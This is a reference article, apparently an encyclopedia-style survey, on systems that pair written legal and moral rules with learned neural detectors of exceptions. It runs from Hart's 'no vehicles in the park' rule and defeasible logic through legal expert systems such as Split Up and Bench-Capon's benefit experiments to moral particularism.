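# Written rules with a learned detector of exceptions: hybrid symbolic and neural systems for normative reasoning

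## Default rules, exceptions and what a learned module can contribute

Normative reasoning applies norms, which are rules that make an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted in given circumstances. Traffic codes, tax statutes and hospital protocols consist largely of norms. For decades, programmers have written norms in logical notation and used a program called a rule engine to draw conclusions from them. A rule engine can list the rules behind each of its answers, which is much of its appeal in law and ethics. It handles exceptions badly, because almost every norm has circumstances in which sensible people would not follow it, and nobody has found a way to write them all down.

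One family of proposals, from the legal expert systems of around 1990 to the language-model systems of 2026, keeps the norms in a rule engine and leaves all or part of the task of recognizing exceptions to a component trained on examples. This component, usually a neural network, is the exception detector. A short, famous rule from legal philosophy is enough to show how the two parts fit together.

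In a lecture at Harvard in 1957, the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy automobiles. Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with a harder case, a working military truck that some patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, gives a later variation, an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but hardly anybody would turn it away.

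### From a strict conditional to a default

A programmer might begin by writing Hart's rule as a strict conditional, the "if … then" of classical logic:

`vehicle → forbidden(enter)`

The ambulance is a vehicle, so the engine derives that it must stay out. Adding the heart attack to the facts does not change this, because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises can add conclusions but never remove one. Adding a rule that lifts the prohibition in emergencies creates a contradiction, because the engine then derives both that the ambulance is forbidden to enter and that it is not. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction.

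The obvious repair puts the exception inside the condition:

`vehicle ∧ ¬emergency → forbidden(enter)`

This encoding handles the ambulance correctly but fails to forbid the ordinary car. To forbid the car, the engine has to prove that there is no emergency, and the facts usually don't state whether there is one. The engine then draws no conclusion, so the car is not forbidden. Each further exception adds another negative that the engine must prove before the rule forbids anything.

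A default rule is a rule whose conclusion holds unless something in the case defeats it:

`forbidden(enter) ← vehicle, not exception`

The arrow reads "if" and the comma reads "and". The word `not` stands for negation as failure, which means the engine treats a statement as false when it cannot derive it from the rules and facts it has. The sign ¬ instead requires a proof that the statement is false. For the ordinary car, the engine searches for a derivation of `exception`, finds none, and derives the prohibition. If we add the rule `exception ← emergency` and the fact of the heart attack, the search succeeds, `not exception` fails, and the engine no longer derives the prohibition. This reasoning is non-monotonic because an added fact can remove a conclusion.

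Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, take norms in general to behave like this, and their example is far older than Hart's. In Plato's *Republic* one ought to return what one has borrowed, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. They write defaults in the three-part form that goes back to the computer scientist Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980, with a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion:

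`vehicle : ¬exception / forbidden(enter)`

The engine may draw the conclusion if it has proved the prerequisite and cannot prove the negation of the justification. In the park example, this gives the same result as the rule with `not`.

Negation as failure treats whatever the engine cannot prove as false, even when the information is missing. If the heart attack is not in the engine's input, the engine forbids the ambulance just as it forbids a joyrider, and its output does not distinguish the two cases.

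### Priorities, defeaters and what to do after a violation

Drafters of statutes usually write two rules and mark which one prevails, often with "subject to" or "despite", rather than adding a "not exception" condition to the general rule. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law (2022)* builds both phrases into L4, a formal language for legal rules. For example, section 1 of a park by-law could forbid vehicles "subject to section 2", where section 2 admits ambulances. Alternatively, section 2 could admit ambulances "despite section 1". Ambulances may enter under either version, but "despite" lets the drafter add the exception without changing the general rule.

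The usual formalism for this is defeasible deontic logic ("deontic" means concerning duty). Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, happen to use the park:

`r1: Park, Vehicle ⇒O ¬Enter`
`r2: Park, Emergency ⇒O Enter`

The arrow ⇒O makes its conclusion obligatory by default, so r1 obliges drivers to stay out and r2 obliges them to go in. Both rules apply to the ambulance. The logic is sceptical, which means that when two rules collide and nothing ranks them it draws neither conclusion. Entry is then permitted only in a weak sense, that no prohibition is derivable. A priority is an ordering that settles which of two conflicting rules prevails:

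`r2 > r1`

With this line the engine derives that the ambulance must enter. That may be more than the council wanted, since r2 now obliges anybody with an emergency to drive into the park. A defeater is more modest. It blocks another rule's conclusion without establishing one of its own:

`r3: Park, Emergency ⇝O Enter`

Replacing r2 with r3 removes the prohibition without creating a duty to enter. Governatori and colleagues consider defeaters suitable for expressing explicit permissions, which in law typically work as exceptions to prohibitions.

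Dennis and Perea del Olmo, in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, tried the same device on Covid-19 guidance, following the philosopher John Horty in treating simple "oughts" as defeasible. An unvaccinated person ought not to go to work; a defeater removes that duty for key workers without sending them to work. They found a practical benefit in keeping exceptions apart from rules: a programmer can add an exception later without rewriting anything already there. (They also found that their logic handled sequences badly. It recommended both obtaining a patient's consent and examining the patient, with no indication that consent comes first.)

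A complete theory in this logic has a set of facts, a set of rules and a priority relation. The rules include defaults, defeaters and strict rules, such as `ambulance → vehicle`, which hold without exception. The engine can derive a conclusion by default only if an applicable rule supports it and each applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the theorem prover SPINdle on such theories to check the actions of a game-playing agent, and the time needed grows only linearly with the size of the theory. The facts come from a labelling function, which maps each state of the game to the statements true in it. This function is trivial to write for a version of Pac-Man, but at a park gate, working out which statements are true is most of the problem.

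Priorities and negation as failure are closely related. Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty*, turn one into the other mechanically. They take the conditions that the stronger rule has and the weaker rule lacks, and add each of them to the weaker rule behind a `not`. Applied to r2 > r1, the recipe gives

`r1′: Park, Vehicle, not Emergency ⇒O ¬Enter`

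which is the default rule of the previous section with the exception spelled out.

Contrary-to-duty rules are easy to confuse with exceptions. Such a rule prescribes what to do once someone has violated another norm, or cannot avoid violating it. Governatori and colleagues write it as a chain:

`r4: Park, Vehicle ⇒O ¬Enter ⊗ PayFine`

The rule is a chain of duties that requires drivers to stay out and, if they enter anyway, to pay a fine. The ambulance driver owes no fine because the exception removed the duty to stay out. The joyrider broke that duty and therefore owes the fine. Real statutes combine exceptions with chains of this kind. Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act of 2009 forbids credit activity without a licence and attaches a civil penalty of 2,000 units. In this notation, the licence is an exception and the penalty is the second link of a chain.

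Encoding the rules can erase this difference. Besold and colleagues encode contrary-to-duty rules with the same priority method, so the original duty no longer applies once the facts include its violation. For a car already inside the park, the engine would derive the fine but not that the car should have stayed out. That is convenient for deciding what to do next, but a reader of the output could not tell the joyrider from a driver who had agreed to pay for entry.

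### Why the list of exceptions stays incomplete

So far the exception has been a single word, "emergency". A council could try to do without a learned component by listing every exception in advance, such as ambulances, fire engines, the gardener's truck and wheelchairs. According to Caputo, the code then keeps growing, because each definition and exception needs definitions and exceptions of its own.

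The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called the underlying difficulty open texture. Here, a legal or moral term has open texture when its application to new cases is not settled in advance. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, complains that a generation of law professors has used the phrase as a synonym for vagueness. Vagueness is uncertainty people can already foresee, such as whether dusk counts under a rule requiring headlights after dark, whereas open texture is the possibility that even a precise term becomes vague when something unforeseen happens. J.L. Austin's example was a goldfinch that meets every criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes.

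Unlike the goldfinch, the ambulance shows a failure of the rule rather than of language. An ambulance is a vehicle on any reading, but applying the rule plainly gives a bad result. Schauer distinguishes this "legal open texture" from the linguistic kind, and courts have had to deal with it. In 1889, New York's statute on wills let anyone named in a will inherit, with listed exceptions for fraud, duress and incapacity. Elmer Palmer was named in his grandfather's will and killed him. None of the exceptions covered murder by the heir, but the court in *Riggs v. Palmer* refused him the inheritance anyway.

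A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, traces the ambulance exception to the social practice of giving and taking instructions rather than to the word "vehicle". The same emergency would excuse someone who had been told to fetch soup meat, though the two instructions share no wording. A network trained to sort vehicles from non-vehicles could therefore do so perfectly and still bar the ambulance, because the emergency has no bearing on what counts as a vehicle.

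In *The Concept of Law*, Hart held that legal rules are always open to exceptions whose grounds nobody can specify in advance, as if each rule ended in an unfinished "unless". Schauer thinks this was a mistake. He argues that it describes the habits of common-law judges, and that a legal system may choose otherwise, accepting some bad results because it does not trust judges or police officers to rewrite rules as they go. The objection applies with some force to machines, since adding a learned exception detector to a rule engine gives it a power that a legislature might deliberately withhold from a human guard. A council that agreed with Schauer could close the list of exceptions, accept the occasional absurd result, and need a neural network only to recognise the listed facts.

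Closing the list would not remove open texture, however. Licato (2021), in *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, cites a traffic regulation that vehicles keep to the right "as far as is reasonably safe". Any exhaustive list of what is reasonably safe would make the regulation too rigid for conditions its drafters did not foresee. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a defence of formally verified legal AI, concedes that there may be no uniquely correct formalisation of an open-textured argument. It maintains that a checker can still verify the argument's structure, meaning that it covers every required factor in the right order, with valid steps between them.

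Courts manage open texture by deciding cases. On Hart's account, as Caputo retells it, each decision becomes a precedent, and after enough of them people can see where a new dispute falls among the old ones. A classifier trained on decided cases does something loosely similar, but it gives no reasons, which is a large difference.

### A network that supplies the exception

A neural network classifier is a program that takes a description of a case, encoded as a list of numbers, and gives a score to each of a few labels, here "exceptional" and "ordinary". Each unit of the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to it and passes the result to the next layer. Besold and colleagues summarise the standard training method, backpropagation. The programmer presents cases whose correct label is known. Many times over, the program measures the error E between the actual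 and correct output and changes the weights W slightly to reduce it, ΔW = −η∇E, where the small number η sets the size of the step. The programmer holds back some labelled cases to test afterwards whether what the network learned carries over to new cases.

The detector outputs a score, say 0.93 for "exceptional", and a threshold converts it into the yes or no that the rule engine requires. A threshold of one half is right only if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Let M be the harm of barring a case that deserves an exception, A the harm of admitting one that does not, and p the probability that the case is exceptional. Admitting is the better choice when p·M > (1 − p)·A, that is, when p > A/(A + M). If barring an ambulance is 99 times as bad as admitting a stray car, the threshold should be 0.01. This calculation assumes that the score can serve as a probability, so that about nine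 in ten of the cases scored 0.9 are exceptional, which training does not guarantee.

The two parts now connect through a single atom, as logicians call a basic statement:

`forbidden(enter) ← vehicle, not exception`
`exception ← score(case) ≥ 0.5`

Suppose a white van arrives at the park gate with its siren on, after a caller has reported a man collapsed by the pond. The camera software adds `vehicle` to the facts. The network receives the image and the text of the call and outputs 0.93, which exceeds 0.5, so `exception` holds. The engine tries to derive `forbidden(enter)`, but `not exception` fails and no other rule forbids entry, so the barrier opens. For a bakery van with a score of 0.04, `exception` is underivable and the prohibition stands. The log for the ambulance would show that the park rule did not apply because the case was exceptional, based on a score of 0.93. It would not explain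 the score, and the reliability of the decision depends on the detector's error rate.

Licato illustrates what can go wrong with a thought experiment in which a homeowners' association buys a robot to guard its park. After some trouble with a toy car, the manufacturer installs a network trained on hundreds of thousands of enforcement decisions that law students have labelled appropriate or inappropriate. The robot correctly stops a model of motorcycle that nobody in town has seen before, but it also blocks an ambulance and pushes back when the crew push past. Then a gang arrives on nearly identical mini-mopeds. The network scores some at 50.01% and others at 49.99%, so the robot expels half the gang, a difference in treatment that the association's technician can explain but not justify.

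The robot is invented, so it isn't evidence about real ones, but two of its problems are general. Exceptions are rare, so even a large collection of ordinary enforcement decisions contains few to learn from. Any threshold also treats some nearly identical cases differently. Written rules share this problem (a limit of 75 decibels separates 74.9 from 75.1), but everyone can see where a written rule draws the line and argue about it.

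### Three roles for the detector

The proposals differ in how much of the handling of exceptions they leave to the learned component. This reference groups them by that component's role: fact recognition, direct judgement or exception learning. These categories are this reference's own, and the systems' builders mostly do not use them to describe their work.

In fact recognition, people write the exception and the network only establishes whether the facts named in it are present:

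`exception ← ambulance, siren_on`

Training the network requires pictures or descriptions labelled "ambulance" or "no ambulance", "siren on" or "siren off". Labelling them takes no legal judgement, there are plenty of examples, and the same detector can be used for every other rule that mentions ambulances. The entire condition stays readable, so if the barrier stays down, an inspector can find out whether the rule omitted the case or the network failed to detect the siren. Like the list, this approach doesn't cover exceptions that nobody wrote down. If a neighbour drives the heart attack victim out of the park in a private car, no written exception applies and the rule still forbids it.

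Direct judgement removes the written condition, as in the worked example above, where the network's score alone made the case exceptional. It could in principle admit the neighbour. The training data must now be whole cases, and the people who label them must decide whether the rule ought to apply. They need some idea of what the rule is for, and they will sometimes disagree. The labels are also specific to one rule. When Licato's association replaces its ban on vehicles with a limit on noisy devices, the manufacturer explains that the old network is useless and that it will have to collect new data. People can still read the general rule and see that the system made an exception to it, but they can't tell whether the siren, the word "collapsed" or the colour of the van tipped the score.

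The line between these two roles is less sharp than it looks in the notation. Whether a siren is on is a fact. Whether there is an "emergency" is partly a judgement, because whoever labels the training cases must decide if a sprained ankle counts, and whether something is a "reasonable exception" is entirely a judgement. A system's rule can therefore be easy to read while all the difficulty lies in deciding whether one of its terms applies.

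Exception learning changes the system itself. It begins with the bare prohibition and a record of decisions, in which guards have let in ambulances and fire engines on call and turned away an ambulance whose crew wanted lunch by the pond. From these the system acquires a new exception, or a new priority between existing rules:

`exception ← emergency_vehicle, on_call`

Without the case of the lunching crew, the record would not distinguish an ambulance on call from any other ambulance, and the learned exception would be too broad. The data therefore need to include outcomes, contrasting cases, and descriptions that already contain the relevant features. If the learned exception is a written rule, people can read it, dispute it and strike it out before it takes effect. An exception learned as a change in network weights is as opaque as in direct judgement, and it may be hard to tell that anything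 has changed.

One system can play several roles. It might learn a written exception from past cases and then use a separate network to recognise a siren.

### Two components, or one network

In the design traced above, a network passes a symbol to an engine. In the terms of Mättas, Järv and Tammet's survey of neurosymbolic AI from 2020 to mid-2026, the neural part produces a symbolic representation. In other designs, the neural part takes symbols as input or works under constraints that they impose. The survey counts a system that calls an outside tool as neurosymbolic only if symbols with a well-defined meaning take a direct part in learning or inference. The park system qualifies because its answer depends on a derivation.

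In *On the Relationship between I-O Logic and Connectionism*, Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues (2010) use a distinction from a 1995 paper by Melanie Hilario between hybrid systems, in which a neural and a symbolic component interact, and unification systems, in which a network alone carries out the symbolic computation. They build a unification system. Applied to the park, their method would give the network an input unit for each fact, a middle unit for each rule and an output unit for each obligation. A connection with negative weight from the emergency rule's unit to the prohibition's output unit would represent that rule's priority and suppress the prohibition when both rules fire.

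Before any training, the two designs can give identical answers, but training affects them differently. In a hybrid, someone can retrain the siren detector every week without changing a word of the park rule the council passed. In a unified network, the rule is itself a set of weights, so training on new cases can alter it. Someone then has to extract the rule from the weights again to see how it has changed.

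## Neural networks in legal expert systems, 1989–1999

In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated some fifty pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. She had no legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, report that exceptions were mostly easy to handle, as long as the Act listed them. Section 11, for example, makes certain people citizens "subject to" a subsection that excludes some of them. In shortened form, the group's rule was

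`citizen ← conditions_of_11(1), not prevented_by_11(2)`

Foundlings were harder to handle because the Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, a program that treats every "not" as negation as failure finds no qualifying parent and derives that the child has none. This counts as showing the contrary, so the program refuses citizenship, which is the opposite of the section's purpose. The group avoided this by having the program ask its user about the parents' status only after both parents had been identified.

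The Act also uses open-textured terms, such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse", without defining them. The program assumed that such conditions were satisfied and stated the assumption in its answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. It treated discretion similarly. The Act lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances, so the program had a second rule that applied if the Secretary of State had decided to do so. Both kinds of question were left for a person to answer. Sergot and colleagues thought that rules of thumb drawn from earlier cases might answer some of these questions, but not all, and did not include such rules in their program.

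### Consulting past cases

Edwina Rissland and David Skalak built CABARET, first described in 1989, at the University of Massachusetts. They held, as Hart had, that legal rules have tacit exceptions. The system switched between a rule engine and a program that compared past cases, and it dealt with the American tax deduction for a home office. If a taxpayer met every condition but one, CABARET looked for cases in which a court had allowed the deduction anyway. If the taxpayer met them all, it could look for cases in which a court had still refused the deduction. CABARET contained no neural network, and a lawyer could read the cases behind its exceptions.

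PROLEXS, a project begun in 1986 at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, used neural networks in a system meant to advise tenants on Dutch landlord and tenant law. Its designers kept legislation, case law and practical experience in separate modules, each in whatever notation suited it, and the modules posted their conclusions to a shared store called a blackboard. Neural networks became popular during the project, and the design could include them as another kind of module.

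Bench-Capon (1995), in a *Book Review* of the thesis in which Robert Walker set out this architecture, found a weakness in it. The program that manages the blackboard has access to each module's conclusion but not to the reasoning behind it. When the legislation and the case law disagree, it can go only by which module posted a statement, or which statement came first. A lawyer might want a close precedent to defeat the statute and a remote one to yield to it, and the program can't tell them apart. Attaching a number to each conclusion doesn't solve this, because 0.8 may be a probability in one module and the raw output of a network in another. (PROLEXS itself used no numerical certainties, so it escaped that part of the problem.)

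Of the three roles, a neural network in PROLEXS came closest to fact recognition, because it supplied statements for other modules to use. But a statement about an open-textured term is partly a judgement, so the match is not exact.

### Bench-Capon's invented benefit

Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, had by then tested what such a network learns. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), he wrote that networks were attractive because a body of decided cases would be enough, without anyone having to understand the field of law. He asked whether a network could classify cases successfully, whether anyone examining it could find an acceptable rationale, and whether anyone could derive rules from it.

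To judge the rationale a network had learned, Bench-Capon needed a field in which he already knew the correct one. He invented a welfare benefit that pays pensioners the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital if they meet six conditions. The table follows the order of difficulty given in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, a later description of the data by Steging, Renooij and colleagues, including Bench-Capon.

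| Condition | What the network has to learn |
|---|---|
| The claimant is the patient's spouse | One input must be "yes" |
| The claimant is not absent from the UK | One input must be "no" |
| The claimant's capital does not exceed £3,000 | A threshold |
| The claimant paid contributions in four of the last five years | A count over five inputs |
| The claimant is of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men) | A threshold that depends on another input |
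| The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital for an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles for an out-patient | A threshold whose direction depends on another input |

Bench-Capon acknowledged that six exact conditions have no open texture. The problem only looks open-textured to someone who doesn't know the conditions, and the network was not given them. He also ran versions with blurred boundaries and got broadly the same results.

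A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. For each condition, it made 200 of the 1,200 ineligible cases fail that condition and filled in their other features at random. It also gave every case 52 irrelevant features, which brought the number of inputs to 64. Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers (those between input and output), none with more than 24 units in a layer. They classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new cases correctly, respectively. His first answer was therefore yes, and he thought this accuracy might be acceptable even in a legal application.

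He then built test cases that satisfied every condition except possibly the one on age, and varied the age from 0 to 100 for both sexes. The output should have stayed at 0 until age 60 or 65, depending on sex, and then jumped to 1. In the networks with one and two hidden layers it was close to 1 at every age, so they would have granted the benefit regardless of age. The network with three hidden layers responded to age, but its threshold was much too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. This network was also the least accurate of the three. None of the networks had learned the condition on distance.

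The way the program generated the cases explains how networks that had missed two conditions out of six could be 99% accurate. Suppose that a random value fails any given condition half the time, and that a network knows every condition except age and distance. It correctly rejects the 800 cases designed to fail on the four conditions it knows. The 400 cases designed to fail on age or distance have random values elsewhere, so half of them also fail the first known condition, half of the remainder fail the second, and so on:

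200 + 100 + 50 + 25 = 375

The network therefore rejects 1,175 of the 1,200 ineligible cases. It also accepts all the eligible ones, so it is right in nearly 99% of the 2,400 cases. When Bench-Capon used test cases that failed on only one condition, accuracy dropped to between 72% and 77%.

He then retrained the networks on cases in which each ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. The network with three hidden layers never scored much above 80%. The other two reached about 98% on the single-failure test and now had imperfect thresholds for age and distance. Women qualified at 45 and men at 50, fifteen years too early but with the correct gap between them, and the distance threshold was 40 miles instead of 50. On the original test, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25%, the same as before retraining, when it had ignored age.

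A classifier has a sound rationale if it reaches its answers on the grounds that the rules make relevant. Bench-Capon's second answer was that a network can have a sound rationale if it is trained on the right cases, but that its accuracy does not prove that it has one. Somebody must already know the conditions to prepare the cases and check the result. Real claims might resemble the second training set, since people with no chance of a benefit seldom apply for it. He found this plausible but warned against relying on it, because it assumes that claimants have some understanding of the rules.

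For the third question, Bench-Capon trained the network in reverse, to produce the features from the outcome. A feature with no bearing on eligibility should come out near 0.5. Being a spouse (0.995) and being absent from the country (0.016) were both far from that value. But two irrelevant features (0.776 and 0.720) were further from it than sex (0.354), which was relevant. Distance came out at 0.56, since living far away helps some claimants and disqualifies others. The values gave a fair idea of which features mattered but almost no idea of how they combined. He concluded that a network may help to test a hypothesis about the rules but is much less useful for finding one.

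His networks decided whole cases without a rule engine, so they count as direct judgement in this report's terms. His third question was whether exception learning could follow from direct judgement, and his answer was close to no for any condition that combines features.

### The same benefit in 2021

One could object that Bench-Capon's networks were primitive and his training set was tiny. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, tested this objection by repeating the experiment with modern training software on 2,400 and 50,000 cases. They kept the networks about as small as the originals and repeated each experiment 50 times. They also made test sets in which a single condition decides every case. The table gives average accuracy for the network with one hidden layer. An ineligible claimant may fail several conditions in the "mixed" training sets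 but fails exactly one in the "single-failure" sets.

| Training cases | Mixed test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

A program that granted every claim would score 42.5% on the age test and 50% on the distance test, so the network in the first row had learned almost nothing about either. Training on twenty times as many cases of the same kind helped only a little. Changing the kind of case helped far more, and the network learned more about age and distance from 2,400 single-failure cases than from 50,000 mixed ones. Choosing a network by the mixed test alone would have led to the wrong choice, because the network in the second row scored lowest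 on that test.

Such networks learned the two conditions almost perfectly, even from mixed cases, when Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant features. In the full version of the benefit, the other conditions had kept the networks from learning these two.

The results were similar for a real statute that contains exceptions. Under the Dutch Civil Code, people must repair the damage they cause by an unlawful act that can be imputed to them. Violating a right or a statutory duty is unlawful unless there is a justification. An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault, or from a cause for which law or common opinion makes them answerable. The duty to repair does not apply if the violated norm was not meant to protect against that kind of damage. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible cases, and networks trained on all of them were perfect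 or nearly so.

Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about a third of the possibilities, still scored 98% to 99% on ordinary tests. Yet where the act was not imputable and everything else pointed to a duty to repair, they wrongly found a duty 87.5% of the time, according to Steging and colleagues. (The accuracy of 91% to 94% that they give for the same test implies something between half and three quarters, which is still poor.) The test of unlawfulness, which includes the exception for justified acts, went better, at 92% to 95% accuracy against 67% for always finding a duty. (The paper's formulas attach the names "unlawfulness" and "imputability" to the wrong conditions, but the sizes of its test sets fit the Code.)

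The sizes of the test sets also suggest why. To learn that a condition matters, a network needs cases in which that condition makes the difference. Only 16 of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair fail on imputability alone. A training set of 500 has 250 cases without a duty, so on average about four of them fail on imputability alone and about fifteen on unlawfulness alone.

As a remedy, Steging and colleagues propose first checking the network's accuracy. Experts then design a separate test for each condition and, where the network fails one, add training cases whose outcome depends on that condition. This requires somebody who can state the condition. The method suits a detector that recognises facts, because testers can use the written exception to decide which cases to construct. They have no such guide for a detector that makes direct judgements.

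Standard explanation software does not remove the need for such tests. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) applied SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output. These methods showed which features had an effect and how this changed with the training data. But a network could be highly accurate and respond to the right features while having an unsound rationale. Bench-Capon's retrained networks, for example, used age, but with a threshold of 45 for women.

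Programs that learn readable rules also have trouble with this benefit, but their mistakes are easier to see. Steging and colleagues describe HeRo, a program from 2003 that learned defeasible rules from Bench-Capon's cases. It made payment the default and learned grounds for refusing it as readable exceptions. The rules were accurate, but anyone reading them could see that they never mentioned contributions. In another experiment, an expert explained to the learning program why it had misclassified particular cases. After six explanations, its rules were right except for a slightly wrong distance.

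### Split Up

Unlike the invented benefit, Australian family law often has no correct answer for a case. The Family Law Act of 1975 lists factors that a judge must consider when dividing a couple's property after divorce, but does not specify how much each one counts, so two judges who agree on the facts and the law can lawfully award different shares. *A Hybrid Rule–Neural Approach for the Automation of Legal Reasoning* (Stranieri, Zeleznikow and colleagues, 1999) treats this discretion as a distinct form of open texture. The paper's system, Split Up, predicts what a judge would decide.

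*Using Toulmin Argumentation to develop an Online Dispute Resolution Environment* (Zeleznikow, 2005) explains that judges in these cases follow five steps, and that Split Up carries out two of them. One is to determine which assets go into the common pool. This involves little discretion, and the developers used rules for it. The other is to decide what percentage of the pool each spouse receives. Experts in family law identified 94 factors relevant to this decision. A single network with 94 inputs would have needed tens of thousands of cases, but the team had 103, all from unreported judgments.

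They therefore broke the decision into 35 small inferences, each with only a few inputs. According to Stranieri and Zeleznikow (2000), in *Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law*, neural networks handled the 20 inferences in which judges have latitude to weigh factors, and rules obtained from experts handled the 15 whose terms were well defined. For both kinds of inference, the experts believed they could name nearly all the relevant factors. They did not believe this about child custody, which the team considered unsuitable for the method.

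The inferences form a tree. At the top, a network takes three ratings as inputs (the husband's contributions relative to the wife's, his relative resources and the wealth of the marriage) and produces a percentage. Lower inferences produce those ratings from inputs that come from inferences further down. Some training cases contradicted each other, as one would expect where judges have discretion, and the team removed only the ones that experts thought were mistakes.

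A neural network does not explain its output, so the team modelled Split Up's explanations on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. His book *The Uses of Argument* (1958) divides an argument into six parts. The data support a claim, a warrant justifies the step between them, and backing supports the warrant. A modality expresses how certain the claim is, and a rebuttal names an exception that would defeat it. Split Up stores each inference in a version of this structure. For the top inference, the claim is that the husband is likely to receive a certain percentage, and the data are the three ratings. The explanation cites sections 79(4) and 75(2) of the Act, and precedents, to show why these ratings are relevant. It justifies the step from ratings to percentage by citing a neural network trained on 103 cases by a proven method.

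The developers compared Split Up's predictions with written judgments and with those of eight lawyers on the same three cases. They also asked experts to assess its content and collected comments from users. Zeleznikow (2013) reports in *Split Up* that judges and registrars of the court tried it too. According to the 1999 article, the comparison with lawyers was favourable. Stranieri and Zeleznikow add that some inferences were "quite at odds" with the lawyers', which they attribute mostly to the small training set. Three cases are enough to reveal a gross fault but too few to estimate an error rate. None of the evaluation methods they list isolates a single factor the way Bench-Capon had with age.

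That omission matters for the explanations. Suppose the network at the top had learned to ignore the spouses' resources, as Bench-Capon's networks had ignored distance. The explanation for any couple would still list resources among the data and cite section 75(2) to show that they are relevant. It would be identical to the explanation accompanying a network that weighed resources properly and arrived at the same percentage. Within a single inference, then, the explanation gives the grounds that the law makes relevant, whether or not the network used them.

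The explanation is more faithful between inferences, because the rating for contributions that a user reads is the same one the next network received. Someone who disputes the result can therefore trace it to a particular rating. A network with three inputs is also small enough to test systematically, which would hardly be possible with 94 inputs.

Zeleznikow acknowledges that Split Up generates its explanations independently of the process that reaches its conclusions. He defends this by appeal to legal realism, which holds that judges often decide first and find the rules afterwards. If the realists are right, Split Up's explanations reflect its reasoning no less accurately than a court's do. But the explanation would cite the same section of the Act whether or not a wife's years of running the household affected her share, so she could not learn from it whether they did.

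Split Up used its neural networks to make judgements directly, not to recognise exceptions. The team trained the networks on commonplace cases and deliberately left out landmark cases, which change the law. They also dropped the modality and the rebuttal from Toulmin's structure because both were difficult to program. The rebuttal would have held any exception. For a marriage so unusual that the ordinary weighing should not have applied, Split Up would still have produced a percentage and the usual form of explanation.

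## Networks trained on moral cases and the dispute over whether exceptions can be written down, 2006–2013

Split Up's developers avoided child custody because their experts did not believe they could name nearly all the relevant factors. Some philosophers think the same problem applies to all of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) contrasts these particularists, who deny that morality is best understood in terms of principles, with generalists, who affirm it. If the particularists are right, nobody can list every exception to a moral norm, and a learned detector might do something that no written rule could.

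### Reasons that depend on the case

Jonathan Dancy, one of the best-known and most radical particularists, notes that borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to her. But if she stole the book from a library, Dancy thinks the borrowing is no reason at all to return it to her, not even a reason outweighed by the library's claim.

Other reasons can support opposite conclusions in different cases. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy holds that moral reasons work the same way, so a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. He calls this view holism.

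He concludes from holism that moral competence cannot consist in knowing principles. We could add an exception for stolen goods to "return what you borrow", but another fact might cancel that exception, for instance if the library has since told the friend to keep the book. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) describes the particularist as claiming that either nobody can state in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason, or nobody can state in finite terms how the reasons in a case combine. If the second claim is true, even a complete list of relevant features would not be enough.

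Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith asked how anyone could then learn right from wrong. People learn from a limited number of examples and then judge new cases. There is nothing to learn unless the right acts have something in common, and if a learner can pick that up, it seems that somebody could state it. Dancy suggested in 1999 that neural networks might offer an answer, since they generalise from examples to new cases without anyone giving them a principle. Paul Churchland's *Rules* similarly uses neural models to explain how people store moral knowledge and apply it in real time.

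However, networks also pose a problem for particularists. A trained network is a finite formula, so if one could judge moral cases as well as people do, a finite description of moral competence would exist. The remaining dispute would be over whether people could understand it.

### Jack and Jill

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Ontario, tested Dancy's suggestion. According to Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Guarini's first network learned from 22 short cases and then classified 38 others fairly well. Jack killing Jill counted as permissible in a case where innocent lives were saved, but not in one where he made a lot of money. The network could become biased for or against one sex unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in the training cases.

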